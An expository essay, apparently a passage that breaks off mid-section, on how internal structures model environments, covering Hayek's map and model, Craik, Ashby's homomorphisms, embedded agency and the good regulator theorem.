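# How an internal structure can model its environment well enough to guide behaviour

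## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

An internal model is a structure inside a system, such as a brain, a machine or a computer program, whose states and changes correspond to some of those in the system's environment. The predictors that aimed anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War had an internal model made of gears. The gears represented the aircraft's future position, so that the gun pointed to where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have long used the idea of an internal model to explain how anything can act on an event that has not happened yet. Machine learning researchers now search trained neural networks for internal models that nobody deliberately designed.

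The economist Friedrich Hayek worked on the problem as a student in Vienna around 1920 and returned to it in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He asked how an organism, which is one part of the physical world, can form within itself a sub-system that reflects some features of that world as a whole, and how this "partial reproduction of the environmental order" lets the organism behave appropriately towards its surroundings. He thought the differences between the inner and outer orders needed explaining as much as the similarities.

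Hayek used "order" to mean a set of elements and certain relations between them. Completely different elements can have the same order. For example, a swarm of fireflies, a flock of birds and a flight of aeroplanes can all move in the same pattern. A brain can therefore deal with grass and apples without containing anything green or round, as long as the events in the brain are related to one another, in some respects, as the events outside are.

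Colour vision illustrates what "partial" means here. Wavelengths of light lie on a line from short to long, but the hues people see form a circle. The circle preserves the order of the wavelengths, as Hayek pointed out, while purple and pure red, which correspond to no single wavelength, join the two ends. Many physically different mixtures of light look the same white. The inner order therefore keeps some outer relations (which hue lies next to which), drops some distinctions between mixtures, and adds a relation that the outer order lacks, the nearness of violet to red.

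### Between a full copy and no copy

An organism cannot hold a complete copy of the world. Suppose it can be in *m* distinguishable states and everything outside it can be in *n*. Together they can be in as many as *m* × *n* states, and a one-to-one copy would need a separate state of the organism for each, which is impossible once *n* is more than one. Leaving the organism out of the copy helps little, because its surroundings have far more states than it has. Hayek also argued that a structure that contains a model and acts on it must be more complex than the model, and so more complex than any object the model can reproduce. If that is right, no brain could hold a complete model of a brain like itself.

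At the opposite extreme, if the events inside an organism bore no relation to the events outside, they would guide its behaviour no better than chance. Hayek granted that a structure might survive because its reactions happened to suit what came next, but he did not think it likely.

Hayek thought it a fortunate accident that a partial copy can work at all. Events in the world do not all depend strongly on one another, so an organism can predict many of them from a small selection of the others. For example, a person crossing a road needs to know the speed of the nearest car but not the height of the tide.

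Ignoring differences also saves learning. Hayek imagined three groups of ten events each, where any member of the first group, combined with any member of the second and any member of the third, produces the same result. An organism that treated every event as unique would have to learn a thousand combinations separately. If it already treats the members of each group as alike, a single experience covers them all. (Hayek called the lasting apparatus that does this grouping the "map", and the passing picture of a particular situation the "model".)

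### Isomorphism and homomorphism

Two mathematical terms make the idea of a shared order precise. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of two structures that preserves every relation in question. For example, a twelve-hour clock that shows only the hour can be matched with a ring of twelve lamps that light up one after another. If one o'clock is matched with the first lamp, two o'clock with the second and so on, each step of the hand corresponds to a step of the light, and someone who saw only the lamps could tell the hour exactly.

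W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an early textbook on control in machines and animals, compares an electrical circuit, a differential equation, and a heavy wheel driven through a spring. If their constants match, all three give the same output for the same input, however long the test lasts, so an engineer can work with whichever is easiest to handle.

A homomorphism is a looser matching that may merge several states of the larger structure into one state of the smaller, provided that it preserves how states follow one another. If the clock's readings are reduced to "odd" and "even", most of the information is lost, but the present reading still determines the next because odd and even alternate, including at the step from twelve to one.

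The same clock can be reduced to two readings, "before five" (one to four) and "from five on" (five to twelve). If the hour is one, two or three, the next reading is again "before five", but if the hour is four, the next reading is "from five on". The present reading no longer determines the next one, because that depends on the exact hour, which the reduced readings omit.

In symbols, let *s* be the exact hour, next(*s*) the hour after it, and h(*s*) the group to which *s* belongs. The reduction is a homomorphism if there is some rule next′, working on the groups alone, such that for every *s*

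h(next(*s*)) = next′(h(*s*)).

*Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025), a mathematical treatment of learning agents, describes the same condition for decision problems. Simplifying the system and then running the simplified version for a step must give the same result as running the real system for a step and then simplifying. From three o'clock, stepping gives four, which simplifies to even, and simplifying first gives odd, which also steps to even. For the split at five, no rule next′ exists, because three and four share a group but their successors, four and five, do not.

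A reduction can fail this test and still predict fairly well. Someone who sees only "before five" or "from five on", and always guesses that the next reading will be the same, is right at ten of the twelve hours but misses both changes in the reading. A high prediction score is therefore weak evidence that a structure has captured how its object works, at least until we know which cases it gets wrong.

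Ashby advised an observer in this position to look for finer distinctions until the unpredictability went away, but he did not think the observer needed all of them. The rules for multiplying odd and even numbers (odd times odd is odd, everything else is even) are a tiny part of arithmetic, yet they are complete in themselves, because whether a product is odd or even depends only on whether its factors are odd or even. The same system may allow several such simplifications, and a statement that is true of one may be false of another.

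The condition also doesn't determine whether a simplification is useful. Sorting the hours into odd and even satisfies it, but doesn't help a patient who takes a pill at three, six, nine and twelve. Sorting them by their remainder after division by three would help much more, and is also a homomorphism. But a shop assistant who goes home at five needs the split that fails the condition. She can use it to decide whether to leave now, though not to work out when it will be time to leave.

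### Craik's small-scale model

Hayek cited an earlier book on how a model might guide behaviour. Its author, Kenneth Craik, was a Cambridge psychologist who, according to the Science Museum Group's entry *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914*, spent part of the war investigating the "human factor" in the design of military control panels and cockpits. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thought works by running a small-scale model of reality, and he broke the process into three steps:

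1. Translation of an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols.
2. Operations on those symbols, such as inference or calculation, which yield further symbols.
3. Translation of the result back into outside events, or at least a check of the result against them.

An engineer turns the span of a bridge and the weight of a train into numbers, calculates the strain, and then has the bridge built to the design. Building bridges at random and driving trains over them would give much the same answer but cost more. Craik supposed that in the brain, the sense organs translate events into patterns of nervous activity, these patterns excite other patterns, and the outcome drives the muscles. Under the homomorphism condition, such a process can be trusted if translating a state with h and then operating on the symbols with next′ gives the same result as letting the environment change and then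 translating its new state with h.

Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates. He meant that the model works in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the moment. It need not look like the process, as he illustrated with the tide predictor of William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin.

The height of the tide at a port is roughly a sum of regular oscillations, each with an astronomical cause:

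height(*t*) = average level + *A*₁ cos(*ω*₁*t* + *φ*₁) + *A*₂ cos(*ω*₂*t* + *φ*₂) + …

Here *A* is the size of an oscillation, *ω* its speed, and *φ* the point in its cycle at which it starts. Thomson's first working machine, from 1872, combined ten such components. According to the Science Museum Group's *William Thomson's Tide Predicting Machine, 1872*, each component has a shaft with a crank that carries a pulley, and gears turn the shafts at speeds broadly in proportion to the real cycles. A wire over all the pulleys adds up their movements, and the machine draws the sum as a curve. It could draw a year of tides for one harbour in about four hours. NTSLF, a British tide and sea-level service, describes a later machine of the same kind, in which the largest pulley represents the moon's twice-daily pull and another represents the pull of the sun.

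Using a tide-predicting machine involves all three of Craik's steps. First, someone records the water level at the port for at least a year, splits the record into its components, and sets the pulleys to match, as the National Oceanography Centre's *Simulating the rise and fall of ocean tides* describes. Then someone turns the crank, and finally a navigator reads the curve as water levels. The machine contains no water and no moon, and one could study its brass wheels for a long time without guessing what they were for.

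Craik offered his theory as a hypothesis and called the anatomical and electrical evidence for it scanty. He wrote that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, either because it has properties that its object lacks or because it lacks properties that its object has. He also warned that a symbol is liable to mislead if it stands for two distinct types of thing. This looks too strict as a general rule. Each reading on the odd-and-even clock stands for six different hours, but this causes no errors because all six lead to the same next reading. Merging states causes problems when they lead to different results or require different actions.

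### Adding actions

The clock and the tide run by themselves, but Craik's small-scale model was also meant to include the organism's own possible actions, so that the organism could try out alternatives and pick the best before acting. Four terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, help describe this.

A state is a description of everything about the environment at one moment that affects what can happen next. In a board game, it would be the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. An action is something the agent can do in that state. The transition function, written P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), gives the probability that state *s*′ comes next if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed and, in some settings, its goal.

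The transition function belongs to the environment and the policy belongs to the agent. A beginner at chess may know what every move does to the board and still play badly. It is much less obvious whether an agent can have a good policy when nothing inside it corresponds to the transition function.

With actions and chance added, the clock's condition takes a form that Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, write out in full. For every state *s*, action *a* and group *y*,

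P′(*y* | h(*s*), *a*) = the sum of P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) over all states *s*′ in group *y*.

The simplified model has to give each group the total probability that the environment gives to the members of that group. Say the clock has a button that moves the hand forward by one hour or by two, with equal chances. From any odd hour, the next reading is even with probability ½, so grouping the hours into odd and even meets this condition. The split at five fails again. From one o'clock the hand moves to two or three, so the next reading is before five with probability ½ + ½ = 1, while from three o'clock that probability is only ½.

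Zhang and colleagues also require that merged states give the agent the same observation. They describe the whole condition as deliberately strong, and note that people often want to preserve less, for example only the agent's expected reward from each state, or only the best policy.

A transformer is a neural network, a large calculation with many adjustable numbers. It reads a sequence of items, such as words or moves in a game, and combines information from the earlier items to give a probability for each possible next one. Training adjusts the numbers over many sequences so that the items that actually came next get higher probabilities. This training does not refer to the states of whatever produced the sequences, so if the network forms an internal model of that source, the model is a by-product of learning to predict the sequences.

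### Three questions for every case

Philosophers dispute whether an internal structure that corresponds to the world also *represents* it. We can ask three simpler questions about a brain, a governor or a network without first settling that dispute, and the tide predictor illustrates what an answer looks like.

*What order in the environment does the structure preserve?* The tide predictor preserves the relative speeds of the main astronomical cycles, along with their sizes and timing at one port.

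Thomson's tide-predicting machine is an incomplete model of the tide. It used only ten of the tide's components, while modern analyses often use 120 or more, and none of its pulleys represents the weather. According to Ocean Motion's *Observing and Predicting Tides Background*, local wind and air pressure are in most cases the main causes of the difference between the predicted and actual tide.

*How does the structure affect what the system does?* The tide predictor affected events only through people who read its curves and acted on them. In 1940 the British Admiralty used such machines to work out when a German invasion was most likely, and the planners of the Normandy landings later relied on them. An animal has no one to read its internal structure and act on it, so for an animal the answer has to name some process that leads from the structure to the movement.

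## Hayek's account of the brain as a map and a model

In Hayek's theory, nerve impulses link an animal's internal structure to its movements. He began by asking how impulses could produce different sensations, such as red and green, when physiologists had found no difference in kind between the impulses in different fibres of the same sense. If a surgeon cut two such fibres and joined the lower part of each to the upper part of the other, Hayek expected both to go on working, with their effects exchanged. He concluded that the sensation depends on the fibre's position in the nervous system, which determines what other impulses it sets off, rather than on the impulse itself.

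Hayek called the further impulses that an impulse sets off its "following". The organism treats two impulses with the same following as the same event. If their followings only partly overlap, it treats them as alike in some respects and different in others. For example, the sight of a flame and the touch of hot metal might both set off impulses to pull back, and to that extent they belong to one class.

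### How linkages build the map

When several stimuli act on an organism at the same time, connections form between the nerve cells they excite. Hayek called such a connection a "linkage". He avoided the word "experience" because, on his theory, the first impulse ever to reach the higher centres of the brain has no "following" of other impulses and therefore no quality. It can't feel like anything or stand for anything until later linkages give it a place among other impulses. He concluded from this that the brain keeps only connections, which produce a remembered image afresh, rather than storing the image itself.

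The resulting network records which stimuli have occurred together in the past, but nothing about what any stimulus is like in itself. Hayek compared it to a map, as the psychologist Edward Tolman had recently done in his work on rats, but he had in mind a schematic railway map rather than one drawn to scale. A railway map of this kind shows which stations the trains connect and in what order, but not the distances between them. A passenger might change trains twice between two stations that are five minutes apart on foot. In the brain, the lines are the paths that impulses can take. Hayek also thought there were many such maps, one above another. The lower ones guide a narrow range of responses and filter what reaches the higher ones.

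A record of which events occur together is a limited guide to action because it doesn't show which events cause others. An animal with a linkage between a cock's crowing and the sunrise can use one to predict the other. But silencing the cock won't delay the sunrise, and the linkage would be the same if the crowing did cause the sunrise.

### Five sources of error

Hayek gave five reasons why the map must be incomplete and in places wrong:

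1. The sense organs select and merge. People have no receptors for radio waves, and a blow on the eyeball produces a flash of light. The same vibration is a sound to the ear and a tremor to the skin.
2. The organism meets only part of the world. On an island without predators, the approach of a large animal has never gone together with pain, so the map contains no such connection.
3. Many of the signals that reach the higher centres come from the body. If a certain smell usually arrives when an animal is hungry, the smell and the hunger become linked, whatever the relations between things outside.
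4. The anatomy of the brain makes some connections easier to form than others and may rule some out, so two events can go together regularly and leave little trace.
5. The higher centres often receive signals for whole groups of stimuli, which lower centres have formed for purposes of their own. If a lower centre groups everything that approaches the eye quickly, because all of it calls for a blink, that signal cannot help the higher centres to tell a ball from a bird.

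These faults don't all matter equally. Merging two events can be harmless, as with the clock's odd and even hours. A map of one island works well until the animal leaves or a predator arrives. The linkage between smell and hunger is different because it may add a relation that the outside order lacks.

Hayek expected new linkages to bring the inner order gradually closer to the outer one, but he gave little reason to think that they must. He also held that as the network grows denser, any new linkage becomes less likely to change the network's general character, so old errors would tend to persist along with what the network already had right.

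### The lasting map and the momentary model

The map changes slowly, over a lifetime, and does not by itself show where the animal is now. That information is in the pattern of impulses travelling through the network at a given moment, which Hayek called the "model". If all nervous activity stopped for an instant, the map would remain but the model would disappear.

Hayek compared the map and the model to a war game in which officers move counters over a map. The counters are all alike, and each gets its meaning only from its position. To make the game more like the brain, he added that new counters may appear from outside during play, and that the counters wear tracks in the map as they move. He also imagined a pliable substance moving through tubes bored in soft material. Where the pressure is high, the substance seeps into the wall and eventually opens a new channel. The tubes represent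 the map and the moving substance represents the model, so the model both depends on the map and slowly alters it.

Hayek's model corresponds to the present reading in the clock example, and his map to the rule next′, which gives the following reading. The map also fills the role of h, which sorts outside states into groups, because the connections determine which stimuli count as alike. Hayek later found the word "map" misleading and suggested that it was more like a construction set, which supplies the parts for models of particular situations, or a theory of how the world works.

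### Running ahead of events

Each active impulse tends to set off the impulses that have become connected with it. Some of these stand for events that have not happened yet but have usually followed the current ones. The model therefore represents what is likely to happen next, and signals from the senses keep correcting it.

In Hayek's account, two effects prevent the blur that would result if every chain of impulses ran on freely. When several chains lead to the same impulses, their effects add up and strengthen those impulses. When chains lead to incompatible results, such as two objects in the same place at the same moment, they inhibit each other and neither result forms.

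In Hayek's account, the same two effects produce purposive behaviour. Suppose a hungry dog sees meat on the other side of a fence. The sight of the yard sets off impulses that stand for many possible outcomes, and hunger sets off impulses that stand for eating. The impulses that stand for reaching the meat are reinforced by both, so they become stronger than the rest. Running straight at the meat has led to food before, but the sight of the fence sets off impulses that block that course. The dog can still dig or walk round through the gate. Each of these courses also sets off impulses that stand for effort or pain, and the dog takes the one with the least resistance overall.

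Oliva (2015), in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, argues that Hayek's account of purpose owes much to cybernetics, particularly the idea that a system can steer towards a goal by using its remaining error to correct its course. Hayek's account explains how a future result could influence present behaviour, because a representation of that result already exists in the brain and helps cause the movement. It doesn't explain how the dog distinguishes meat it expects to eat from meat it is eating. Impulses in the same network represent both, and a model that predicted events without marking them as predictions would be dangerous to the animal.

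### One rule for a thousand cases

A model can anticipate events only as far as the map has connections for the situation, which is why grouping matters so much. Hayek gives an example with three groups of ten events. For a hare, group A might be ten predators, group B ten kinds of open ground, and group C ten signs that a predator has noticed it. The result, X, would be an attack.

The hare needs only one rule, "A and B and C produce X", but something also has to assign the thirty events to the three groups. Thirty assignments and one rule make 31 items, compared with 1,000 if each combination were learned separately. With a fourth group of ten, there would be 41 items instead of 10,000. Grouping requires fewer items because it adds the sizes of the groups, whereas learning each combination separately multiplies them.

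Hayek assumed that the members of a group had already proved equivalent in all other respects. This is a reason to expect them to be equivalent in the new respect, but it doesn't guarantee it. Suppose one of the ten predators eats only fish. The rule is then wrong in 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 of the 1,000 cases, and a hare that cannot tell this animal from the other nine cannot learn the exception. Hayek's answer was multiple classification, in which the same event can belong to many classes at once. The fish-eater can then count as a predator in some circumstances and as something harmless in others, but the hare has to do some of the learning that grouping had spared it.

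### Structures that last

Hayek wanted to show that a model could arise without anyone making it, so he imagined a universe consisting only of a cloud of particles that differ solely in their effects on each other. Some particles combine into structures. A complex structure generally needs more special conditions to survive than a simple one, because more things can break it up.

Some structures survive without having any purpose, because a harmful force moves them out of danger before it can destroy them. A drop of mercury slips from under a weight that would squash it, and a leaf turns in a high wind until it offers little resistance.

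A structure would do better if it responded to events that usually come before harm, and better still if it kept traces of the order of past events so that it could acquire new responses. A single event is seldom a reliable sign of what will follow, so the structure also needs to respond to combinations of events, according to what each combination is likely to produce. To do this correctly, it must contain internal events that are related to one another somewhat as the outside events are. Hayek called this arrangement of internal events a model.

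The thought experiment makes it plausible that such structures, once they existed, would last longer than others, but it doesn't explain how the first ones would form. The final step is also weaker than it looks, because anticipation alone doesn't require anything as organised as the groups A, B and C. A long list of separate responses, one for each combination, would protect a structure just as well. Hayek rejected such a list because of its size and the time it would take to learn, so his case for an internal model depends on economy.

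An internal model, in turn, can be economical only because, as it happens, events do not all depend strongly on one another. Parts of the world are nearly self-contained, and some of them have few enough relevant elements for an organism to match each with an element of its own. If a result depends on three yes-or-no conditions, there are 2³ = 8 cases. If it depended on a hundred conditions, with no way of grouping them, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases, and no animal could learn them by any method.

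### Can a brain explain itself?

Hayek defended his claim that a brain can never fully model itself by distinguishing between explaining the principle on which something works and explaining its workings in detail. A person can understand the principle of a clock, or of waves on the sea, without being able to say where the hands of a particular clock will be or what shape the next wave will have. Hayek thought that people could explain the principle on which the brain works, but never its workings in detail.

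Hayek argues that to explain something is to classify it, and that an object's complexity is the number of classes it belongs to. If there are *n* classes and a thing may or may not belong to each, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and a device that responds differently to each combination needs 2ⁿ responses. For ten classes that is 1,024 responses, far more than the ten properties that any one object can have. He concludes that a classifying device must be more complex than anything it classifies, so it cannot classify a device as complex as itself.

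The argument uses "complex" in two senses. An object's complexity is the number of properties it has, while the device's complexity is the number of kinds of thing it can tell apart. These are different quantities, so one being larger than the other doesn't show that the device can't classify itself.

Hayek came close to a sound argument when he wrote about classifying the possible schemes of classification. If a device gives one of *r* responses to each of *k* kinds of object, there are *r*ᵏ possible devices of its type. With two responses and three kinds of object, there are 2³ = 8. A device would need eight responses to respond differently to each of these, but it has only two. So no device with at least two responses and at least two kinds of object can tell apart all the devices of its own type in a single response.

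A brain can get round this limit by responding more than once or by using tools. Three yes-or-no answers in a row are enough to pick out one device among eight. For tools, Hayek gave the example of a calculating machine that can display numbers only up to 999,999,999. He said it cannot work out how many different operations it can perform. Counting only the additions of two different whole numbers, the answer is 500,000,000 squared, which is too long for the display. But a person can use the machine to multiply five by five, write down 25, and write sixteen zeros after it. The display limits what a person can find out with the machine and a sheet of paper much less than it limits what the machine can show at once.

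Hayek allowed that people who knew the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that reproduced its action and predicted what the brain would do. This greatly weakens his claim that the brain can never explain its own operations, unless "explain" means to hold the whole explanation in one mind at one time.

A complete description of a thing does not have to be larger than the thing, either. Programmers can write a short program that prints its own full text. The program contains a passage that it uses twice, once to work out what to print and once as part of the printed result. But the program cannot find out its own next step by first running a copy of itself, because the copy would reach the same point and start another copy, without end. A system can therefore contain its own description, but it cannot predict its own next step by running that description in full. This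 agrees with the earlier counting argument, which ruled out a separate internal state for every state of the whole, because a set of rules can be far smaller than the list of states it governs.

### Agents inside their worlds

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) take up the same problem for artificial agents in *Embedded Agency*, where they compare a person playing a video game with a robot in the physical world. The player is outside the game and could, with a good enough memory, hold all of it in mind, whereas the robot is part of the world it has to understand. Like Hayek, they conclude that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the robot, and that "an agent can't fit inside its own head".

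They see a consequence for learning that Hayek did not discuss. Bayesian theory, the standard theory of learning from evidence, starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and lowers the probability of those that fit the observations badly. Its strongest guarantees assume that the true world is on the list, which it can't be if the agent is too small to hold even one complete and accurate description of a world. Such an agent may still predict well, but its probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden causes may be bad.

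Demski and Garrabrant also describe a difficulty that a larger map would not solve. If someone maps a road that is still under construction, and the builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong, no map will be accurate, because the road depends on the map. Hayek's railway diagram does not affect the tracks, but an animal's expectations affect its behaviour, which in turn affects other animals that are trying to anticipate it.

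They concede that an agent much smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, but still be able to work out the consequences only roughly. Computation would then limit the agent more than storage would.

In the Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares invented by the mathematician John Conway, the colour of each square at the next step depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rules are short, and the grid may be infinite. Predicting one square a single step ahead requires knowing the colours of 9 squares. Predicting it two steps ahead requires a block of 25, and a hundred steps ahead requires a block of 201 × 201, or 40,401. Looking further ahead therefore takes more information even when events depend only on their surroundings, which is the kind of limited dependence Hayek thought fortunate.

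In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use the Game of Life as an example of a world that can contain an agent. The big world hypothesis is the idea that an agent may be too small relative to its world to learn a final best solution, and should keep adjusting an approximate one. In their formal version, the agent is a finite patch of the same stuff as everything else. They prove that, however large the patch, its finite internal state puts some sequences of inputs and outputs out of its reach.

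They also prove that an agent of this kind does worse if it stops learning, which would support Hayek's picture of a map that is never finished. The result depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Lewandowski and colleagues give it a goal they call interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In symbols, interactivity is

K(future) − K(future | past),

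where K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest one that does so when given its past behaviour. No agent can calculate this exactly, so in practice they compare the prediction errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that continues to learn. If learning stops, the two are the same and the score is zero. An agent with this goal therefore has to go on learning almost by definition. Whether an animal does depends on whether its surroundings keep changing in ways that matter to it, and the proof doesn't settle that.

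Hayek wrote that no explaining agent can ever explain objects of its own kind. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict him. They describe idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and whose list of possible worlds includes worlds that contain the agents themselves. Because the true world is on the list, the predictions converge on the truth, and agents of the same kind can form consistent expectations of one another. The construction relies on a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines, including machines that consult it, and that answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents built on such oracles need unlimited processing power, which no brain has. But the result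 shows that being of the same kind is no obstacle in principle, and that the difficulty comes from being finite.

### How the theory has fared

Hayek nearly withheld his book because, when it was almost finished, the psychologist Donald Hebb published *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), which contained a similar theory of sensation and much more physiology. Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. Hayek decided to publish because he thought the detail had kept Hebb from stating the general principles clearly. Hayek's book had little effect on psychologists. In a 1976 letter to the neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster, which appears in *Fuster's “Prólogo” to Hayek's El Orden Sensorial* (2012), he said that he had seen no specific reaction to his way of thinking.

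Fuster (2011), in *Hayek in Today's Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that later research supports Hayek. According to Fuster, groups of nerve cells that are active together form networks, small networks sit inside larger ones, and a network, once formed, serves as memory and shapes later perception. These findings support Hayek's general outline well, but they support Hebb's theory equally well, and they don't test the boldest claim in Hayek's book, that a sensory quality consists of nothing but its relations to other qualities.

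The philosopher Barry Smith is more critical. In *The Connectionist Mind* (1997), he reads Hayek as a forerunner of connectionism, the study of networks of simple units that learn by changing the strength of their connections. He objects that the theory has no room for planning or deliberate reasoning. This seems too strong, since trying out alternative courses on the model is a kind of planning, even if Hayek only sketched it. Smith also asks why, if everyone builds a map from individual experience, different people's senses are so alike and stable, and how newborn babies can do so much.

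Hayek wrote as though each animal began life with no linkages in its higher centres, but he said that this was a simplification and that much of the process of forming them probably took place in the evolution of the species. He did not explain how the next generation could inherit a linkage, which forms when two impulses occur together in one animal's nervous system.

It may be unfair to judge Hayek's account by present-day theories of mind. Rust (2013), in *Hayek, Connectionism, and Scientific Naturalism*, warns that such comparisons misconstrue what Hayek was trying to do. Hayek cared less about whether the details were right than about what would count as an explanation of the mind at all, and he called the central chapters, which contain the map and the model, more amateurish than the rest.

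Still, Hayek explains in those chapters how an internal order could guide behaviour, though he leaves out most of what an engineer would need to build one. He gives no rule for how much a linkage strengthens with each repetition or weakens when two events stop occurring together. His linkages form between impulses that occur at the same time, but a model that predicts events needs connections that run from the earlier event to the later one. Hayek also found it hard to explain why the brain's picture of its surroundings persists when the stimuli stop. He supposed that impulses might keep circulating and re-exciting one another until a new stimulus displaced them, and he referred the reader to Hebb for the details.

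## The thermostat, the steam-engine governor and the doorstop: does control require a model?

Hayek argued only that an internal model saves an organism a great deal of learning. Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and W. Ross Ashby made a stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They argued that whatever regulates a system as successfully and as simply as possible has to be a model of it. A regulator keeps some quantity within set limits despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A brain does the same for the body, so Conant and Ashby expected their proof to give brain science a theoretical basis.

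### The good regulator theorem

Their set-up has three parts. The system is in some state *s*, which varies by chance. The regulator gives a response *r*. The state and the response together determine an outcome, *z* = f(*r*, *s*). Conant and Ashby measured the regulator's success by the entropy of the outcome:

H = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and grows as outcomes become more varied. They preferred it to an average error because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

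Suppose a greenhouse has equal numbers of cold, mild and hot days, and its regulator can heat it, cool it or do nothing:

| Response | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | right | too hot | too hot |
| Do nothing | too cold | right | too hot |
| Cool | too cold | too cold | right |

A regulator that heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days always gets the temperature right, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. If it tosses a coin on mild days to choose between doing nothing and cooling, the temperature is right five times in six and too cold once in six, and the entropy rises to 0.65.

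The proof generalises from this case. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B, and that A is at least as common as B overall. If it always gave the response that leads to A, some probability would move from B to A. As it moves, the entropy changes at the rate log₂(p(B)/p(A)), which is negative once A is more common than B. The entropy would therefore fall, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses in any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome.

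The regulator might still choose at random among several such responses. If the greenhouse had two identical heaters, the regulator could switch on either one at random on cold days, with the same outcome. Conant and Ashby called this unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator gives one fixed response in each state, so *r* = h(*s*) for some function h. In their view, this function makes the regulator a model of the system.

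Conant and Ashby admitted that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex, so even on their own terms they had not shown that *every* good regulator is one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the mathematician John Baez (2016) and the researcher John Wentworth (2021) pointed out this gap in blog posts.

The function h is a bigger problem, because the theorem allows many states to share a response, whereas Conant and Ashby claim an isomorphism in their summary. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that all the states may share one response. If the greenhouse stood in a deep cave, where the temperature was right every day without heating or cooling, the simplest optimal regulator would do nothing. Its response would still be a function of the weather,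 but a constant one, so it would carry no information about the weather.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator could also qualify as a model just by copying the system's state. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator receives the exact state as its input. If the right response were to repeat that input, a piece of wire would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. An animal has to work out the state of its surroundings from incomplete evidence, and the proof leaves that task out.

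The theorem also leaves out time. It requires only that the function h assign a response to each state, so h need not be a homomorphism. The shop assistant who goes home at five has a fixed response to every hour, so she would count as a model of the clock, although her way of dividing the hours fails the homomorphism condition.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the premises of Conant and Ashby's theorem are very unlikely to hold in real settings such as neural networks. The theorem is a sound result about entropy, but it gives little reason to expect a model in a brain.

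### When a regulator has to keep a model

Wentworth also proposed a repair. His regulator receives information in two rounds and has to remember what it needs from the first round until the second, when it finds out what task it faces. Wentworth shows that under four conditions its memory must match the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first round of information:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by their average payoff.
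2. It has to store information from the first round until it acts.
3. It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one task calls for different behaviour.

Suppose a gardener can tell from the evening sky whether the chance of frost is 10% or 40%. Covering the plants costs 1 and losing them to frost would cost 20, so covering is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 5%. A gardener with only this task would cover the plants either way, and would not need to remember which chance it was. But suppose the gardener may also have to decide whether to drain the water pipes, which costs 6 and prevents frost damage of 20. Draining is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30%, so now the gardener has to remember whether it was 10% or 40%.

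The proof uses the same reasoning. If two observations give the same probabilities, remembering which of them occurred is a waste. If they give different probabilities, some task requires different behaviour, so the memory must distinguish them. The regulator therefore stores the probabilities exactly, though it may store them in any code. A cave greenhouse with one task fails the fourth condition, which is why it needs no model. (A later theorem about agents with many goals also depends on the variety of tasks.)

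Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures success by compression. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces something. If a room's temperature record has a K of 10,000 with the regulator off and 1,000 with it on, the regulator saves Δ = 9,000 bits. Ruffini counts the regulator as containing a model of its world if describing both together takes fewer bits than describing each separately, and calls the difference M. Starting from the assumption that shorter programs are more probable, Ruffini shows that any particular pair of world and regulator that fits the observations has a probability of at most

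C · 2^M · 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant. Ruffini concludes that a regulator with a large saving and a small M is extremely unlikely.

That conclusion goes too far, because the bound applies to one pair of regulator and world at a time. M cannot be much larger than the regulator's shortest description, so a thermostat that takes 500 bits to describe shares at most about 500 bits with any world. Yet it can remove the effects of thousands of different winters from the temperature record. Each winter is improbable, but their probabilities add up, and the thermostat works in nearly all of them.

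### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a different result, which deals with errors that develop over time. Let *e* be the number of degrees by which a room is colder than its target. Let *u* be the heating and *d* the heat loss, both in degrees per hour. Then

rate of change of *e* = *d* − *u*.

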